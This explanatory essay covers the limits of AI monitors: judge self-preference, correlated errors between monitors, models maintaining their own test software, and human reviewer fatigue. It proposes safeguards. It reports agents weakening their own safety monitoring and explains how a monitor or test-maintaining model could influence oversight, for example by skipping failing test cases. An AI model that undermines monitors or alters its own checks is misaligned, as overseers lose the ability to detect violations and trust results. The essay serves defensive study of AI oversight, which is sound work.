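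### Whether a monitor could have something to protect

Some people fear that an AI overseer might act like an infiltrator by choice. The argument depends on five premises:

1. The system pursues goals, at least while it works on a task.
2. Honest oversight would get in the way of some of those goals.
3. The system can recognise this.
4. Its work gives it some influence over the oversight.
5. Its training does not reliably stop it from using that influence.

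Some systems clearly have influence, because models already check one another's work and help maintain tests. There is also good evidence that models pursue goals during a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that models built for long tasks can solve hard problems, but their persistence gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed and paused access.

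Evidence that models have lasting goals that conflict with oversight is much weaker. Anthropic reported that it found no such dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the company's tests. That claim will be harder to defend for later models, because a more capable system would be better at hiding its goals.

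However, the argument doesn't require lasting goals, since a monitor can get in the way of an ordinary task. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents had weakened safety monitoring during routine work. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation.

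The premise about training is the hardest to assess. A system that has learned to value honest oversight has no reason to undermine it, but nobody can yet show that such training holds in every situation a monitor will face. The argument justifies precautions, but it doesn't show that current monitors are trying to protect anything.

### Judges that favour their own answers

A monitor with no hidden goals can still serve the systems it watches, for example by preferring work that resembles its own. In a 2024 study of models judging summaries of news articles, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own summaries tended to prefer them more strongly.

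Later results were less uniform. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated their own answers with how other models rated the same answers. Some models overrated themselves by up to 90%, while others underrated themselves by up to 38%.

A model may also prefer its own answer because it can't tell which answer is better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated this from favouritism by looking at cases where a judge's own answer was the worse of two. They replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge chose the replacement as often as it had chosen its own answer, its mistake had nothing to do with who wrote the answer.

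On average, this kind of confusion explained 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some favouritism remained, and in one set of results it was larger in bigger models. A small version of the Qwen2.5 model chose its own worse answers 37.6% of the time, but only 4.9 percentage points of this remained after the correction. For a version more than four times as large, the figures were 22.3% and 11.9 points. The larger judge made fewer mistakes of this kind, but more of them seemed to depend on whose answer it was. Most of the models Roytburg and colleagues tested are now old.

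*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models with a task that removed differences in writing style. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and all ten then scored the selections from one to seven. When the judges weren't told which model had made a selection, their apparent preference for their own selections disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

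The researchers then added labels, some of them false. Judges gave an average of about 4.9 to selections labelled as their own and 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually made them. All ten judges showed this pattern. Choosing story ingredients is very different from reviewing a security log, but the result suggests that not telling a monitor whose work it is checking would be an easy precaution.

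Hiding models' names from an AI judge may not stop it from favouring related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that judge images and text, found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings among Qwen-based models. This is only weak evidence, since 12 coin tosses would produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time. Self-preference probably does less harm to AI oversight than mistakes the judge shares with the models it oversees, which remain even when it favours none of them.

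### When two monitors miss the same thing

If two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of violations will get past both (0.1 × 0.1). If the monitors are identical, they will miss the same 10%, so the second adds nothing.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the general case:

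shared misses = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two monitors' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each monitor misses 10% of violations, the chance that both miss the same one is 1% + ρ × 9%. With a correlation of 0.5, that means 5.5% of violations get past both monitors, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent.

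Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairs of real models accepted the same false claims, using 15 models whose weights anyone can download. They used the models' written answers and simple classifiers that infer each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models averaged 0.36 when they came from the same family and 0.26 when they came from different families. The table applies those correlations to the two monitors in the example.

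| Two monitors that each miss 10% | Correlation | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Strongly related | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Identical | 1 | 10.0% |

Changing families helps a little in this example, but it made almost no difference in the tests. Pairs from different families accepted 8.9% of the false claims together, while pairs from the same family accepted 9.8%. With another type of classifier, the same-family pairs did slightly better.

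Under the formula, if the monitor from another family misses 15% of violations instead of 10%, the pair jointly misses 4.3%, which cancels the benefit of the lower correlation. Making both monitors more accurate can help more than choosing them from different families. Two monitors from the same family that each miss 5% would jointly miss only about 2%.

Adding more monitors soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with this formula:

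effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ)

The panel's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

Even unanimous agreement was only moderately reassuring. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those. An overseer who referred every disagreement to a person would have sent on 681 items and still missed those 29. But many of the sentences were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them, so some of the apparent errors may have been reasonable readings. Human judges weren't independent either, though by the same measure they provided four to six effective votes.

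A panel of AI judges can be useful even when its members' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 versions of AI judges to check product information for online shops. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another version of the same model.

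Models from different developers can still make very similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

The similarity also seems to increase as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and warned that people may rely more on AI overseers as this happens. None of these studies tested monitors looking for real violations, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

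### Models that maintain their own tests

A model can also influence oversight by working on the software that tests it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model extensively to debug the software used to test it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such work to influence the tests.

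Anthropic judged this risk to be small because it thought its current training was unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is partly circular, since that finding may have relied in part on software that the model had helped to repair. But Anthropic also used outside testers, so its conclusion didn't depend entirely on that software.

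An honest mistake could do similar damage. Suppose a safety test crashes on 30 of its 500 cases, and a model fixes it by skipping any case that causes an error. The test now runs, but if the model being tested behaved worst in those 30 cases, the result looks better than it should. A tired engineer might make the same fix. Anthropic itself warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

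Anthropic continued to rely on its own models when it assessed Claude Opus 4.8. The previous version, Opus 4.7, summarised training records and scored how well the new model followed the company's written principles. A variant of Opus 4.7 was also one of two models that questioned Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 automated test sessions.

The company recognised that the scores might reflect Opus 4.7's biases, and it checked whether the judge scored work more leniently when it was labelled as Claude's. This check would reveal the labelling effect that Chae and colleagues found, but not a mistake that both versions make. The UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, both outside groups, ran their own tests, which were more independent but covered less.

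### Reviewers who see what the monitor sends

Developers often respond to these concerns by noting that people review the monitor's reports. Those reviewers can correct false alarms, but they can't catch the violations the monitor misses if they see only the cases it sends them. In the earlier example, two monitors with a correlation of 0.5 would let 5.5% of violations through even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

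Summaries create a similar problem, because a reviewer who reads an AI summary of a long session can judge only what it includes. People who depend on these summaries may adopt the model's view of what matters, as some regulators adopt their industry's.

Reviewing AI work all day may also make people worse at reviewing it. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Experienced programmers sometimes assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

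The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment, and some of the evidence it cites concerns older kinds of automation. But the basic difficulty has been familiar since 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less prepared when it fails.

The FCA's plan to have agents prepare decisions for people to approve has a weakness, because a supervisor who has agreed with 99 prepared decisions in a row is unlikely to give the hundredth much attention. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will start to "rubber-stamp" an AI system's suggestions. They leave it to regulated firms to prevent this through training and internal procedures, which seems optimistic when those firms are using AI to save staff time.

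### Choosing monitors that fail differently

Human institutions have long dealt with overseers who are too close to the people they oversee, but not all of their remedies suit AI. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the measures people use against secret cooperation, including fines, rewards for informers, audits and staff rotation, and looks for AI equivalents.

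Punishment is one of the harder measures to transfer to AI monitors, because it is often difficult to trace a bad result to a particular part of an AI system, and a developer can alter a penalised model slightly and release it under a new name. Measures that limit what a monitor can do are more promising, because they don't require anyone to blame or deter it.

Using a monitor from a different developer is the simplest example. It removes direct self-preference and stops a company from relying entirely on its own training methods. It usually lowers the correlation between errors, but the results from Gorbett and colleagues show that this alone may not reduce the violations that both models miss. It can also expose private records to a competitor, though a company can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers.

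A developer should choose a second monitor by measuring how many known violations both monitors miss. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. The average difference between pairs from the same model family and pairs from different families was tiny by comparison.

The same researchers offer a partial check for cases where nobody knows the right answers. The check involves asking each monitor about a statement and its opposite, such as whether an agent had permission to delete a file and whether it lacked permission. A monitor that agrees with both must be wrong about one. If two monitors agree with both statements in the same case, they share an error.

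Suppose two monitors accept the same false statement in 10 of 100 cases, and in six of those they contradict themselves by also accepting the true one. The check exposes those six shared errors but misses the other four, where the monitors consistently give the same wrong answer. For models' written answers, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. It uses few enough resources to run all the time, but a good score doesn't show that the monitors are right.

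### Rotation and back-checks

An AI monitor that starts each session without memories doesn't form a long relationship with its targets, so rotation can't help by breaking one up. Replacing the monitor with the next version from the same model family may also preserve most of its blind spots. Rotating between different families could still help, because agents whose training has adapted to one monitor's weaknesses would then face a different monitor. That benefit is a reasonable guess based on human practice, but there is little direct evidence for it so far.

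One advantage of AI monitors is that a new model can go through its predecessor's entire archive, rather than the few files a new human inspector could reread. A developer could do this each time it changes monitors and have people examine the cases on which the old and new models disagree.

Back-checks by people are the best-tested safeguard in human institutions, thanks largely to the audit trial in Gujarat. They are harder to use when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million AI sessions contain a violation and two monitors miss 55 of them. If people reread 1,000 randomly chosen sessions that the monitors had passed, they would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the 55.

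People can estimate how often AI monitors miss violations by planting known ones. If they insert 200 realistic violations and 11 get past both monitors, the joint miss rate is probably around 5%. If each monitor missed 10% and their errors were independent, only about two would get past both. People should design the planted cases themselves, because a model from the same family as the monitors might leave out the kinds of violation that the monitors overlook.

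Planted cases can test only for problems that somebody has thought of, and OpenAI's experience with its long-running model shows that new kinds of failure can appear after testing. People should therefore reread some real sessions, chosen mainly from the riskiest work. As in other back-checks, they should record their own verdict before seeing the monitor's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the human reviewers to keep them attentive, which may be more useful than rotating the models.

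### Who controls the alarm

Every monitor needs a threshold, the level of suspicion at which it raises an alarm. A small change to the threshold can matter more than the choice of model. If a higher threshold raised the miss rate of each of two monitors from 10% to 20%, and the correlation between their misses stayed at 0.5, the share of violations that both missed would rise from 5.5% to 12%.

People should therefore set the threshold, and they should not be people who benefit from fewer alarms. A product team facing a deadline has the same conflict of interest as the Nairobi officials who set their own detection rates. A separate safety team should set the threshold instead, and the company should record every change and the reason for it.

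The same applies to the monitor's code. The systems being monitored should not be able to change that code, and a person who understands each proposed change should have to approve it. These protections can't cover all of a company's software when AI writes most of it, but they only need to cover the essential parts, which are fairly small: the code that records what agents do, the rules for raising alarms, and the answers to the tests.

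Requiring human approval would slow down repairs, sometimes at bad moments. It also works only if the approver reads the code, and someone who has already approved 50 changes that day probably won't. A company could limit how many changes each person reviews, and occasionally include a deliberately faulty one to see whether the reviewer notices. Changes to tests deserve at least as much attention as changes to the product, since the XZ attacker hid malicious code among test files.
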